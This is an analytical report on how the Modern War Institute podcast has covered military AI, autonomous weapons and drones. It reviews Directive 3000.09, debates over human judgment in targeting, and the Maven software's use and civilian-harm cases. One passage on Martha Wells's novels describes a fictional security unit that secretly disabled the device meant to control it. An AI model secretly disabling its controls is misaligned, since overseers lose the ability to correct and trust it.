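# The Modern War Institute Podcast on AI and Future Warfare

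## Who makes the podcast, for whom, and how often it turns to AI

The Modern War Institute Podcast is an interview series about current and future warfare. The Modern War Institute (MWI), a research center at the United States Military Academy at West Point, New York, produces it. The academy educates future US Army officers. MWI also publishes articles, holds conferences and runs several smaller podcasts. By the end of October 2026, the podcast's feed held 238 recordings, on subjects from Clausewitz to the Arctic. A minority are about artificial intelligence (AI), weapons that pick their own targets, or drones.

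In an editorial on AI and human-machine teams, the Modern War Institute (2026) said its job is to "generate knowledge to improve how the Army and joint force fight and win." The editors called these topics warfighting requirements and warned that autonomy without accountability erodes trust. Listeners can therefore expect the podcast to treat military AI mainly as something the Army has to master, with ethics as part of doing that well, and to leave the question of whether an army should have such weapons at all to other venues.

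The first episode came out on 23 February 2016. Captain Jake Miraldi of the Modern War Institute (MWI) interviewed Jakub Grygiel, an international relations scholar at Johns Hopkins University, about limited war. In MWI's transcript, *Are We Headed for Limited War?*, Miraldi introduces the show as "an integrative look at war, policy and leadership." Five more episodes followed within two months, according to MWI's dates. John Amble, MWI's editorial director, was one of the hosts by 2017 and has presented most episodes since 2020.

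An endowment from West Point's Class of 1974 pays for the podcast, and the series and its studio now carry the class's name. The West Point Association of Graduates' *WPAOG, MWI Dedicated New Class of 1974 Podcast Recording Studio* (2024) records the dedication of the studio, on the fifth floor of the academy's Washington Hall, on 19 April 2024. The guests included Martin Dempsey, a member of the class and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest military post. Eleven days later, MWI began to credit the class in the show notes for each new episode. Nothing public suggests that the donors choose topics or guests, but they are retired officers giving to their old school, and the podcast is not an outside critic of the Army.

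The podcast's intended audience has widened. In an early description of the feed, the Modern War Institute named the academy's cadets first, then Army leaders and security professionals. By 2024, the Association of Graduates also listed policymakers, scholars and the general public.

### What an episode is like, and how often one appears

One host talks to between one and three guests, occasionally four. Every episode in 2025 ran between 39 and 58 minutes, though some early ones were under 20. Amble's show notes tend to start with a recent event, pose several questions about it and then introduce the guest. The notes for an October 2025 episode on Ukraine are typical, with two paragraphs on how quickly each side neutralizes the other's inventions and then a sentence on the analyst who will explain it. Transcripts are scarce, so anyone who doesn't listen to the audio knows most episodes only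 through these notes. They reliably identify the speakers and the topic, but are a poor guide to how well a guest argued or what came up late in the episode.

The guests are mostly serving or retired officers, civilian defense officials, university scholars, think-tank researchers and authors with a new book. Journalists and novelists also appear.

New episodes have become less frequent. The feed gained 23 recordings in 2024, counting repeats, and 13 in 2025. Eleven appeared in 2026 up to the end of November, with none between 11 March and 29 May or between 5 August and 7 October. Apple's podcast directory has made episodes look even rarer. In October, its page for the Modern War Institute was incomplete and showed 5 August and 8 March as the dates of the two newest episodes. MWI's own index, on the page for *Forty Years of Goldwater-Nichols* (Amble, 2026), lists episodes on 7 and 20 October,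 and five more between the two that Apple showed.

In October and November 2026, MWI also released a book-club podcast, an episode of its combat-story series *The Spear*, and several short interviews with generals, including Faint (2026), in *Five Questions for a General*. The book club shares the main podcast's feed, which slightly inflates the total of 238.

### When officials describe their own programs

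MWI states on its website that everything it publishes is unofficial opinion and does not represent the academy, the Army or the Defense Department, and that it does not screen articles to fit an editorial agenda. The notice protects the institution from having a guest's words taken for policy, but it does not make guests independent, which matters most when they are discussing something they run.

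Alex Miller, for example, was chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff when he came on the podcast in August 2025. According to Modern War Institute's *The Army and Tomorrow's Technologies* (2025), he described how small-unit experiments were driving change and how senior leaders were rethinking the way the Army buys equipment. Few people could know more about either, but Miller also had a stake in both going well, could not discuss classified shortcomings, and had no second guest to dispute his account. The same is true of commanders who describe deployments they led.

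Such testimony is strong evidence of what the Army is trying to do and why, but much weaker evidence of whether a program works. For that, a listener would want a source with less at stake, such as the Pentagon's operational test office, the Government Accountability Office (which audits federal programs for Congress), or an outside researcher with access to the unit.

### Terms, and the American rule on autonomous weapons

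Guests and journalists use "drone," "AI" and "autonomous weapon" loosely, and much confusion in this field starts there.

A *drone* is a vehicle with no crew aboard, usually an aircraft. A person steers most drones by radio or cable, and a drone controlled this way is not autonomous. An *autonomous weapon* is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. It doesn't have to fly or use modern AI. For example, a ship's defensive gun that detects and shoots at incoming missiles by itself fits the definition, even though it uses fairly old computing.

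With a *human in the loop*, someone must approve each attack. A weapon with a *human on the loop* attacks by itself unless the person supervising it steps in, so it is still an autonomous weapon. How useful this supervision is depends on whether the person has the time and information to intervene.

*Decision-support software* gathers and sorts information or suggests options, but people make the decisions. A program that marks possible targets on a map for a staff officer counts as decision support, however advanced its AI. It can still influence who gets attacked, because an officer who approves eighty suggestions an hour is not examining each one closely.

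The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in November 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. Under the 2023 text, designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though news stories often say it does. What is appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation, and the department left the phrase open on purpose. A commander might satisfy it by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on, without approving each shot.

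The more concrete part is a review by senior officials. Before the department formally develops a new autonomous weapon, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before troops receive the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the reviewers consider whether testing shows that the weapon behaves as intended in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and whether operators can understand and control it.

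Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has chosen, are also exempt. A drone whose pilot picks out a tank and lets software steer the last stretch would normally count as semi-autonomous. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

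The directive has two limits relevant to the podcast. It governs weapons, so software that only advises a staff does not need the senior review, even if it greatly speeds up an attack. It is also department policy rather than law, so the Pentagon's leaders can change it without Congress. Any changes since January 2023 would need to be read alongside the terms above.

### Counting the episodes

How often the podcast covers these subjects depends on how episodes are counted. This report counts an episode if its title and notes make AI, autonomous machines or drones the main subject. It counts each interview once, in the year of its first release, because MWI frequently reissues old interviews, often under new titles and sometimes years later. For instance, MWI reissued August Cole's 2020 interview about a robot novel in 2022 as *The Robotic Revolution is Already Here*, and the archive page,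 Modern War Institute's *Class of 1974 MWI Podcast*, lists it again in 2023.

Judging by repeated notes, roughly fifty of the 238 recordings in Modern War Institute's *Latest Episodes* are reissues, which leaves about 185 distinct episodes. Sixteen interviews, close to 9 percent of the distinct episodes, meet the test.

Eight more episodes give these subjects part of the time:

- a 2017 interview with an Israeli general on tunnels and robots
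- a 2018 survey of new technologies
- a 2018 interview with Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military technology
- 2019 interviews with the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work and with two Army modernization officials
- a 2024 episode on Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel
- Miller's interview of 2025
- a March 2026 special on the weapons used in the war with Iran

Including those raises the share to about 13 percent. Modern War Institute's *AI, Robots, and the Future of War* (2018) may also be a reissue, since it opens with the same acknowledgment as an April 2017 episode.

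Three of the sixteen episodes came out in 2024 and three in 2025, while no earlier year had more than two. The podcast released only thirteen recordings in 2025. No 2026 episode clearly qualifies. The 7 October episode opens with the commander of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, and if it proves to be mainly about drones or robots, the total will be seventeen.

Sorting the sixteen by the main question each one poses brings out a change of interest over the decade.

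| Main question | Episodes, by year of first release |
|---|---|
| What will the technology do to war? | *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2016); *Better Analysts, Humans or Machines?* (2017); *AI, Robots, and the Future of War* (2018); *Autonomous Weapons and the Next War* (2018); *How Sci-Fi Can Help Us Think about AI and the Future of War* (2019); *The Robotic Revolution is Upon Us* (2020); *Global Order in the Age of the Drone* (2021); *Bayraktar (Story of a Drone)* (2022) |
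| How should the US military adopt it? | *Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and the Modern Battlefield* (2020); *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024) |
| Who is ahead? | *Who Innovates Wins?* (2023); *Russia's Pursuit of Military AI* (2024); *DeepSeek and the US-China AI Race* (2025); *The Military Technological Arms Race in Ukraine* (2025) |
| How can forces defend against it? | *Defending Against Drones* (2024); *Europe's Airspace Violations and the Counterdrone Challenge* (2025) |
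| What is lawful or right? | None |
| What could go wrong? | None |

Every episode in the top row dates from 2022 or earlier. Since then Amble has asked mostly about rivals and defenses. This is unsurprising, because general speculation about robots was less useful to officers once drones were killing soldiers in Ukraine every day and militias were using them to attack American bases.

The table's two empty rows reflect an editorial choice. In ten years, the Modern War Institute (MWI) has not announced an episode whose main subject is the law of autonomous weapons or the ways military AI can fail the people using it. Its notes for the 2021 drone episode did promise a discussion of how law and morality intersect, as one question among several. Guests may also have talked at length about accidents or civilian deaths in episodes whose titles mention neither. Paul Scharre, the guest of *Autonomous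 Weapons and the Next War*, has written a good deal about how such weapons fail.

The guests MWI names in the notes to these sixteen episodes include three serving officers, two novelists and a larger group of scholars and think-tank analysts, but nobody from an arms-control campaign or a company that builds AI models. The pool of guests has also been small in recent years. Three of the seven episodes since the start of 2023 feature Sam Bendett, who studies the Russian military at CNA, a research organization in Virginia that works largely for the US government.

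## Forecasts, fiction and history: arguments about machines and human judgment

Most of the podcast's early episodes on AI are forecasts. In Miraldi's *Autonomy on the Battlefield with August Cole* (2016), released on 23 December, Cole, a novelist and former defense reporter, discussed the future of autonomous vehicles and weapons. In Modern War Institute's *The Future Autonomous War, with Paul Scharre* (2018), released on 8 May and again in July 2019, Scharre talked about *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, appeared in Modern War Institute's *The Future of Warfare, with Former Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work* (2019), released on 26 June.

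Episode 62, with Jen Snow and James Canton, appeared between late July 2018 and early March 2019, judging by the episodes numbered around it. Snow, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, worked at SOFWERX, an innovation center for US Special Operations Command, and Canton is a futurist. The Modern War Institute summed up their message as a call to keep American troops ahead of accelerating technological trends. Almost any outcome would fit that advice, whereas Scharre and Work made claims specific enough to be proved wrong.

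### Scharre on how people lose control of weapons

Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09. His book *Army of None* (2018) starts from the idea that autonomy comes in degrees. Designers can vary which task they give a machine, how closely a person supervises it, and how complicated its decisions are. A missile that homes in on a ship an officer has picked steers itself but does not select the target. If the same missile searches a stretch of sea for a ship to hit, it has begun to select targets. An armed force can get from one to the other through a series of small upgrades, none of which looks like a decision to build an autonomous weapon.

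Armed forces have often declined to let weapons choose their own targets. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, Scharre told MWI that there were still only isolated examples of such weapons, and asked why, when the technology was decades old. Part of the answer was that officers want to know what they are shooting at. They may also not want a weapon that acts faster than they can follow. The book's example is a 1980s Tomahawk anti-ship missile that could search for its own target. The US Navy retired it without firing it in combat.

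Speed works against this reluctance. A crew facing thirty incoming missiles cannot approve each shot, so warships have automatic modes. If one side's machines react in milliseconds, the other side has a reason to stop requiring human permission too. Each side may see this as defensive, but both end up with less control. Scharre compares this with automated share trading. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 9 percent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. Stock exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but nobody has that power over a battle between two countries' machines.

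Scharre's main evidence on failure is the Patriot air-defense system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet after mistaking it for an enemy missile, killing both crew members. Less than two weeks later, another battery killed a US Navy pilot while responding to a nonexistent ballistic missile. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Engineers can test for the failures they think of, but an enemy will look for failures they missed. Autonomous weapons make this worse because every copy has the same flaw and can repeat the mistake until someone stops it.

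Scharre would keep people for three jobs: operating the weapon where machines cannot, acting as a fail-safe, and making moral judgments. To illustrate the third, he describes a patrol in Afghanistan in 2004, when a girl of five or six circled his sniper team, apparently scouting for the Taliban. The laws of war would have allowed them to shoot her, he writes, but nobody on the team considered it. He does not ask for human approval of every shot, and he accepts automatic defenses for ships. The Patriot cases complicate his argument for a human fail-safe, because the people supervising those batteries had seconds to act and trusted the machine.

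### Work's case for pairing people with machines

Work was one of the main people behind the "third offset," a Pentagon strategy to keep the American lead in conventional war, largely through AI and autonomy. Its central idea was to combine a machine's speed with a person's understanding of the situation. In speeches from 2015 he cited a chess tournament that two amateurs with three ordinary computers had won against grandmasters and stronger machines. Chess programs have since become so good that a human partner rarely helps, so the example now supports pairing people with machines only where the person has knowledge the machine lacks.

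He set out the argument at length in *Transcript from Military AI Applications* (2020), a public conversation with Scharre at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Autonomy, Work said, means letting a machine devise courses of action and choose among them, so everything depends on trust. He recalled that when the United States rushed antitank missiles to Israel during the 1973 war, Israeli soldiers, who had never trained with them, were reluctant to use them. For AI, he proposed checking the algorithm, testing it with operators in messy conditions, and then training the crews who will rely on it.

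Work said categorically that a machine cannot bear blame, so the commander who employs it does. At the CNAS event he also said that the Defense Department never leaves a life-or-death decision to a machine alone. That assurance is weaker than it sounds, because in his account the person may choose a target, a type of target or a group of targets. A missile sent to find any tank of a certain type still selects the particular tank, which makes it an autonomous weapon by the usual definition.

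Scharre and Work agree on much, including that people should direct the use of force. They differ over how far testing can go and which mistake would be worse. When a listener asked Work what would happen once a rich enemy learned to deceive AI systems, he admitted he had no specific answer. He compared AI to naval aviation between the world wars, when the US Navy built, tested and learned without knowing where it would end up. He said he worried about the weaknesses but worried more about falling behind. Scharre's book treats that fear as one of the causes of danger. The naval comparison also makes Work's case look stronger, because aircraft carriers were a gamble that succeeded and other naval gambles have failed.

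### What a story can show a planner

Two novelists made the case for learning about AI and warfare from fiction. In episode 83, released in the second half of 2019, Martha Wells discussed *The Murderbot Diaries*, then a four-volume series. Its narrator is a security guard, part machine and part living tissue, that has secretly disabled the device meant to control it. The Modern War Institute presented the series as a way to think about robots, AI and "manned-unmanned teaming," the military's term for crews and machines working together. The books suit that purpose because Wells's human characters must decide whether to trust a guard whose reasoning they cannot see and whose safeguards have failed without their knowledge.

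Cole returned to the podcast on 27 May 2020 to discuss *Burn-In*, a novel he wrote with Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America. According to the New Books Network's summary, an FBI agent stops a bombing at Washington's Union Station and then receives orders to field-test an advanced police robot. The novel includes hundreds of footnotes to real technology, and the Modern War Institute stressed that many of its inventions already existed in some form. The institute later reran the interview under more urgent titles.

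This kind of fiction reaches planners. In the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *The Future of Irregular Warfare* (2024), the host introduced Singer and Cole as authors whose books are on military and government reading lists around the world. Fiction can combine technologies that specialists study separately and show how someone tired and badly led might use them. It can also expose assumptions, as when a planner has pictured the robot working properly and never asked what the agent should do if it fails.

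A fiction writer can cite a working prototype in a footnote but still has to decide how often it breaks, what a thousand of them cost, and how an enemy will respond. In a fictional command-post scene in Military Strategy Magazine, an AI system presses an officer to fire and warns her that delay raises the risk to NATO forces by 42 percent a minute. The scene shows very well how a precise number can make someone feel pressured to act, but the number is made up and is not a finding about real systems.

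### Could a machine command?

The Modern War Institute's listing for its episode *How Commanders Win Wars*, released on 5 August 2026, labels one section "AI Never Replacing Human Judgment." The wording comes from a question by Amble. Software probably wrote the label, since another in the same list misnames the guest, Matt Cavanaugh, as Matt Wilkie. Cavanaugh is a retired lieutenant colonel who wrote *Who Wins Wars*, a study of Washington, Grant and Eisenhower.

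Cavanaugh does not believe AI could ever replace *supreme command*, by which he means the person with responsibility and authority for a side's military strategy. He would accept AI as an assistant or tool. He granted that at the tactical level machines process information faster and may win more engagements, and he pointed to eastern Ukraine.

Cavanaugh's first argument was moral. He said the most important judgments about "reordering human affairs" will not come from a machine. His second argument concerned surprise. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart advised commanders to take the indirect approach, the one the enemy doesn't expect, but Cavanaugh said this becomes predictable once it is made a rule. That is a fair objection to a fixed rule, but a weak one to software that varies its choices or learns from its opponent. The moral argument is stronger because it is about who should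 have the authority to decide, so it would hold even if a machine made better decisions.

Cavanaugh's history includes Eisenhower's choice between conflicting advice before D-Day. His air commander warned in writing that 70 to 80 percent of the airborne troops would be lost if they were dropped close behind the beaches. General Omar Bradley wanted the drops there anyway, and staff officers in Washington proposed landing much nearer Paris. Eisenhower sided with Bradley, and losses were far lighter than the air commander had feared. A commander with AI would also have to decide which confident estimate to disbelieve. Cavanaugh compares each of his generals with the opponent he beat, which is better than studying winners alone. But nobody in the book had a machine to consult, so the cases cannot support the word "never."

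Anthony King, a sociologist of war at the University of Exeter, told the podcast that the job of command does change with the times. According to the Modern War Institute, he described a shift from command by an individual to "collective command." The interview appeared on 6 March as Modern War Institute's *The Twenty-First-Century General* (2019), so it predates both ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It appeared again on 5 September as Modern War Institute's *The Modern Commander* (2024), whose notes don't indicate the interview's age.

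If King is right, the thing to watch is how software shapes a commander's options, not whether it replaces the commander. Cavanaugh describes the supreme commander as a funnel, with many options going in and one coming out. Software can determine many of the options that go in, even when the general still makes the final choice.

*AI, Automation, and War* (King, 2025) draws on 126 interviews in the American, British and Israeli armed forces, governments and technology industry. King concludes that AI will not replace human commanders, a view close to Cavanaugh's. According to a set of chapter notes on the book, he separates judgment from calculation and finds AI useful for calculation, such as planning routes, combining data and finding targets. He rejects the phrase "human-machine team" because it hides the civilian programmers who keep the software working, often inside military headquarters.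 That argument has aged better than some of his technical case, which relies on older systems such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, since models have improved greatly since then.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

King's own evidence from Gaza, which Alnajar highlights in a review, weakens his conclusion. An Israeli system called the Gospel increased the number of targets produced from between 50 and 100 a year to 100 a day. With another, Lavender, officers had about 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male before authorizing a strike. If these figures are right, a person was in the loop but exercised almost no judgment. The Israeli military has disputed accounts of how its officers used Lavender. King replies that deferring to a machine is still "a collective human choice." Alnajar accepts this but points out that choosing to defer is different from overseeing.

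One response is to stop relying on that last check. Santoro (2026) argues for this in *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an article the Modern War Institute published on 16 April 2026. The article is the closest the institute has come to filling the podcast's gap on law and accountability. Santoro asks readers to imagine that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and a white van appears. Operators look at how and when it moves and how near it is to known threats. Santoro reasons that if those cues are regular enough to guide a person, a model can learn them, and that otherwise the operator is guessing under stress.

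Any method of deciding also has to balance missed threats against civilian deaths. Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, thinks commanders and political leaders should set that balance in advance and build it into the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the system as a whole was failing, rather than overrule individual shots. He believes this is consistent with Directive 3000.09, which doesn't specify where in the process humans should exercise judgment.

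The Patriot deaths support Santoro's argument, since a supervisor with only seconds to act offered little protection. But he assumes an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses," and operators often have more. A soldier may have spoken to the van's driver at a checkpoint ten minutes earlier, for example. Santoro also gives no figures comparing the errors of people and models, and someone watching for a pattern of bad strikes may not recognize the pattern until several have happened.

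Santoro would assign blame by extending the distinctions that military justice already makes between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. An engineer who ignored a known fault would bear more responsibility than one who followed the rules. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defense school, agrees that technology does not create an accountability gap by itself, and blames institutional choices. It gives much more weight than Santoro does to the psychological risk that layers of scores and procedures can act as "a kind of moral car wash," letting leaders feel that a system authorized the killing. Santoro's scheme, which spreads responsibility over engineers, buyers and commanders, could have the same effect unless someone records who decided what. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from a Canadian think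 tank, proposes such records, in a form that outsiders can review.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to move the law in the opposite direction from Santoro. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), it asks Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, arguing that this would make the military more effective. The Gaza figures suggest that such a law would have to address how much time and information the person has, because someone who spent twenty seconds on a decision would satisfy a rule that required only a person's involvement.

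### How the forecasts have held up

The broadest prediction, that AI would become ordinary equipment, has come true. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes it as already part of intelligence, targeting and logistics in armed forces worldwide. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*. He says that fighting in Ukraine, in the Red Sea and between Israel and Iran shows the character of war has changed, and he calls the new era one of "precise mass."

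In April 2020, Work expected planning software that helps commanders develop courses of action to arrive toward the end of a five-year period. That was about right, since King's examples include Ukrainian battle-management systems and experiments with language models for staff work. Work also foresaw much more activity on robotic wingmen for fighter jets, and the US Air Force's prototypes first flew in 2025. He thought missiles that divide up an attack among themselves would be much more common by then, but this is hard to check because armed forces seldom disclose what software a missile carried. He expected robots to replace soldiers in clearing paths through mines and wire in ten years, so that forecast is not yet due.

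Scharre's statement that weapons choosing their own targets were isolated examples is out of date, though it is hard to say by how much. The notes for *Do Androids Dream of Electric War* (2025), an episode of another Army podcast, The Convergence, describe the "burgeoning use" of autonomous weapons in Ukraine and the Middle East. However, they don't distinguish these weapons from uncrewed systems in general, and most drones have a pilot. They also quote a primer written for Congress that said the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. In December 2025 Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice group with its own podcast, that he expected AI to do more of the thinking in war over time.

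His prediction about speed has partly come true. The Army does face pressure to move faster, and in July 2026 Major Michael Brodka, an Army intelligence officer, argued in Prosthetic Gods' *Targeting at Machine Speed* that it should yield to some of that pressure. He says the Army's targeting doctrine still works at a human pace, and he wants autonomous weapons with a person on the loop.

In Axios's *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), Work said AI would change the nature of war and remove some of its uncertainty. This was his boldest claim, and it has held up worst. King thinks faster strikes are making campaigns slower. Armies dig in when sensors can find almost anything that moves, and the fighting in Ukraine has looked more like that than like the quick, decisive war AI enthusiasts expected.

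## Reports from use: the Maven software and drones in combat

In October 2024, the podcast covered AI that soldiers were already using. Modern War Institute's *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024), a 54-minute episode, is about software that helps the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps find targets and pass them to the units that fire. The corps is based in North Carolina and sends troops abroad at short notice. Amble interviewed Emmy Probasco and Igor Mikolic-Torreira of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. According to the Modern War Institute, both were able to observe the corps's work directly.

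Probasco (2024) had set out the findings two months earlier in *Building the Tech Coalition*. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The corps was also a research partner and supplied data. Probasco wanted to explain how the Army got the software built, and left out operational details because they were unsuitable for publication. The report is therefore much better evidence about management than about how well the software finds targets.

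### How the corps improved the software

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then still at the Pentagon, signed a memo creating a team to bring AI into military operations. The team's head, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, wanted to connect intelligence work more closely with combat. He found allies in the corps, including Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer. In 2020 the corps started a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. General John Cogbill of the corps said in a conference speech that the exercise at first covered only spotting targets with AI and sending them digitally to a shooter (MeriTalk, 2024).

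Development ran in 90-day cycles. Contractors changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and their complaints shaped the next round. The first exercises were simple simulations, and in later ones units fired live rounds at practice targets. Because the contracts set goals instead of detailed requirements, managers could drop a company or have two companies attempt the same task. At least 21 firms took part. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main supplier of the screens and workflow, and its engineers worked beside the soldiers. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it.

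Between detecting a target and firing, the work is divided roughly as follows:

1. The software gathers images and other data from satellites, drones and other sensors.
2. Computer-vision algorithms, which recognize objects in images, highlight possible targets.
3. Intelligence analysts review the highlighted images.
4. Soldiers narrow the list to lawful targets, rank them and match them with units that can fire.
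5. The software carries the request up the chain of command, where someone approves or refuses it.
6. The unit fires, and analysts assess the damage.

Maven is decision-support software with a human in the loop. Some soldiers distrusted it at first, and one used profanity to say so. Later, operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy falling, which Probasco considers justified skepticism. This is a good sign, but someone has to notice the drop in accuracy, which is easier in an exercise, where the organizers know what the targets really are.

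In a July 2025 MWI article, Jesse Crifasi, who once handled targeting for the corps's 82nd Airborne Division, favors using AI in targeting, with limits. He calls time the best measure of its value. But he would exclude methods whose results cannot be explained, because a commander must be able to justify a strike as militarily necessary and proportionate. He also wants Army doctrine to specify the points at which a person must decide.

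Crifasi's test, applied strictly, would rule out much modern image recognition, since nobody can fully explain why a neural network labels a shape as a tank. Maven's defenders can reply that an analyst only has to look at the picture to check the label. This works for a tank in a field, but less well for a building, whose use may not be visible from above, or when there are too many pictures to examine properly.

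Crifasi's complaint about language models has become outdated faster. He argued that an off-the-shelf model would not interpret "destroy" as the Army does, which includes preventing a target from performing its main function for the rest of the mission. Current models can apply such a definition when given one, but they still can't determine whether a particular radar is working without recent information about it.

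### Twenty people against two thousand

Probasco claims that the corps, using Maven, matched the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. Such a cell handles targets that may soon move or disappear, and many people consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in American history. The corps's cell had about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

The two figures count people in, or supporting, a targeting cell. The corps's twenty do not include people at the companies that wrote and maintained the software or at the agencies that ran the satellites. The corps clearly needed a much smaller staff, but the labor for the whole job has not necessarily fallen to a hundredth of what it was.

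Probasco gives no figures for either side's speed or output, so it is unclear what "matched" means. The 2003 cell was also working in a war, while the corps achieved its result in the Scarlet Dragon program. The summary accompanying CSET's notice of the episode, *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024), omits this difference and says the corps can target artillery "just as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history."

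The comparison also does not measure mistakes. An efficient cell could still send accurate coordinates for the wrong building, and firing at practice targets cannot show how many civilians would have died. The report also does not cover how the cell would perform if an enemy jammed its communications, put out decoys or attacked the headquarters. These omissions are serious because Kurilla, who championed the project as corps commander, judged its progress by targeting efficiency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a broader criticism of that standard, arguing that a model of war built on efficiency can leave out whether the attacks achieve anything.

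C4ISRNet reported that by August 2024 the corps could pass a target in under a minute, and that Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If twenty people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A single commander who had to approve them all would have less than four seconds for each, while King reports that Israeli officers using Lavender took about 20.

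Luke Moffett, a law professor at Queen's University Belfast, explains what such measures can leave out. In *The Human Cost of AI in War*, a podcast on his book *Algorithms of War*, Moffett (2026) describes the American drone strike that killed Zamarai Ahmadi in Kabul in August 2021. US forces followed Ahmadi's car for eight hours, believing that it carried a bomb. He was an aid worker and had loaded the car with water. The missile hit the car it was aimed at and killed seven children. The military revealed what had happened only after journalists had pressed it for weeks.

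Moffett's distinction between precision and accuracy fits the case, since the weapon was precise and the intelligence was wrong. The strike is weaker evidence against AI, because people watched Ahmadi for a whole working day and still misread him. More time and more human attention are therefore not enough to prevent such mistakes either. The case does show that an army can count its strikes at once but may learn whom it killed much later, or never, so a targeting cell that looks efficient on the day may not look efficient a month later.

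### Maven in wartime and its place in 2026

Maven was used in combat long before the episode. According to The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting Is Already Here*, the Pentagon acknowledged in February 2024 that AI had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, traces Maven's use in those countries and Somalia back to December 2017. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm laborers going home, but the US military rejected his claim.

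The algorithm correctly detected a vehicle but couldn't identify who was inside. Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, with no evidence that the software reduced it. This undercuts the claim that AI makes strikes safer, but doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes Maven assisted is still classified, and the United States had also loosened its rules for attacks in Somalia in 2017.

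Since the episode, Maven has grown from one corps's experiment into standard equipment. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a contract that provided for thousands of users at five major commands. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. Probasco had called Maven's long-term prospects unclear in 2024, but in March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a "program of record," a formal program with a more secure budget, by the end of September.

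Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that officials now also use Maven for supplies, readiness and budgeting. The Marine Corps began a wider licensing arrangement on 1 October, according to Vincent (2026) in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. On 30 November, Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland has also signed a contract for Maven.

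The largest test so far has been the American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. He called the result "magic on the battlefield." The figure shows that the software can support a large air campaign, but like the comparison with 2003, it measures output, and it comes from an official responsible for the technology.

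On the war's first day, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, as Erfan (2026) summarizes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

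David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person made the final decision. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) likewise maintains that human judgment remained central to targeting in the war. Both may be right, but a person's approval helps little if it rests on an old photograph and nobody looked for newer information. Large reductions in staff may remove the people who would have looked.

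US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that flags an outdated image could prevent a repeat of Minab if it uses different data from the software that proposed the target. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, recommends stronger measures after grave civilian harm, including a required pause, an independent audit and a public account. Commanders would resist halting a whole campaign, but they could suspend strikes on one category of target while someone checks the records.

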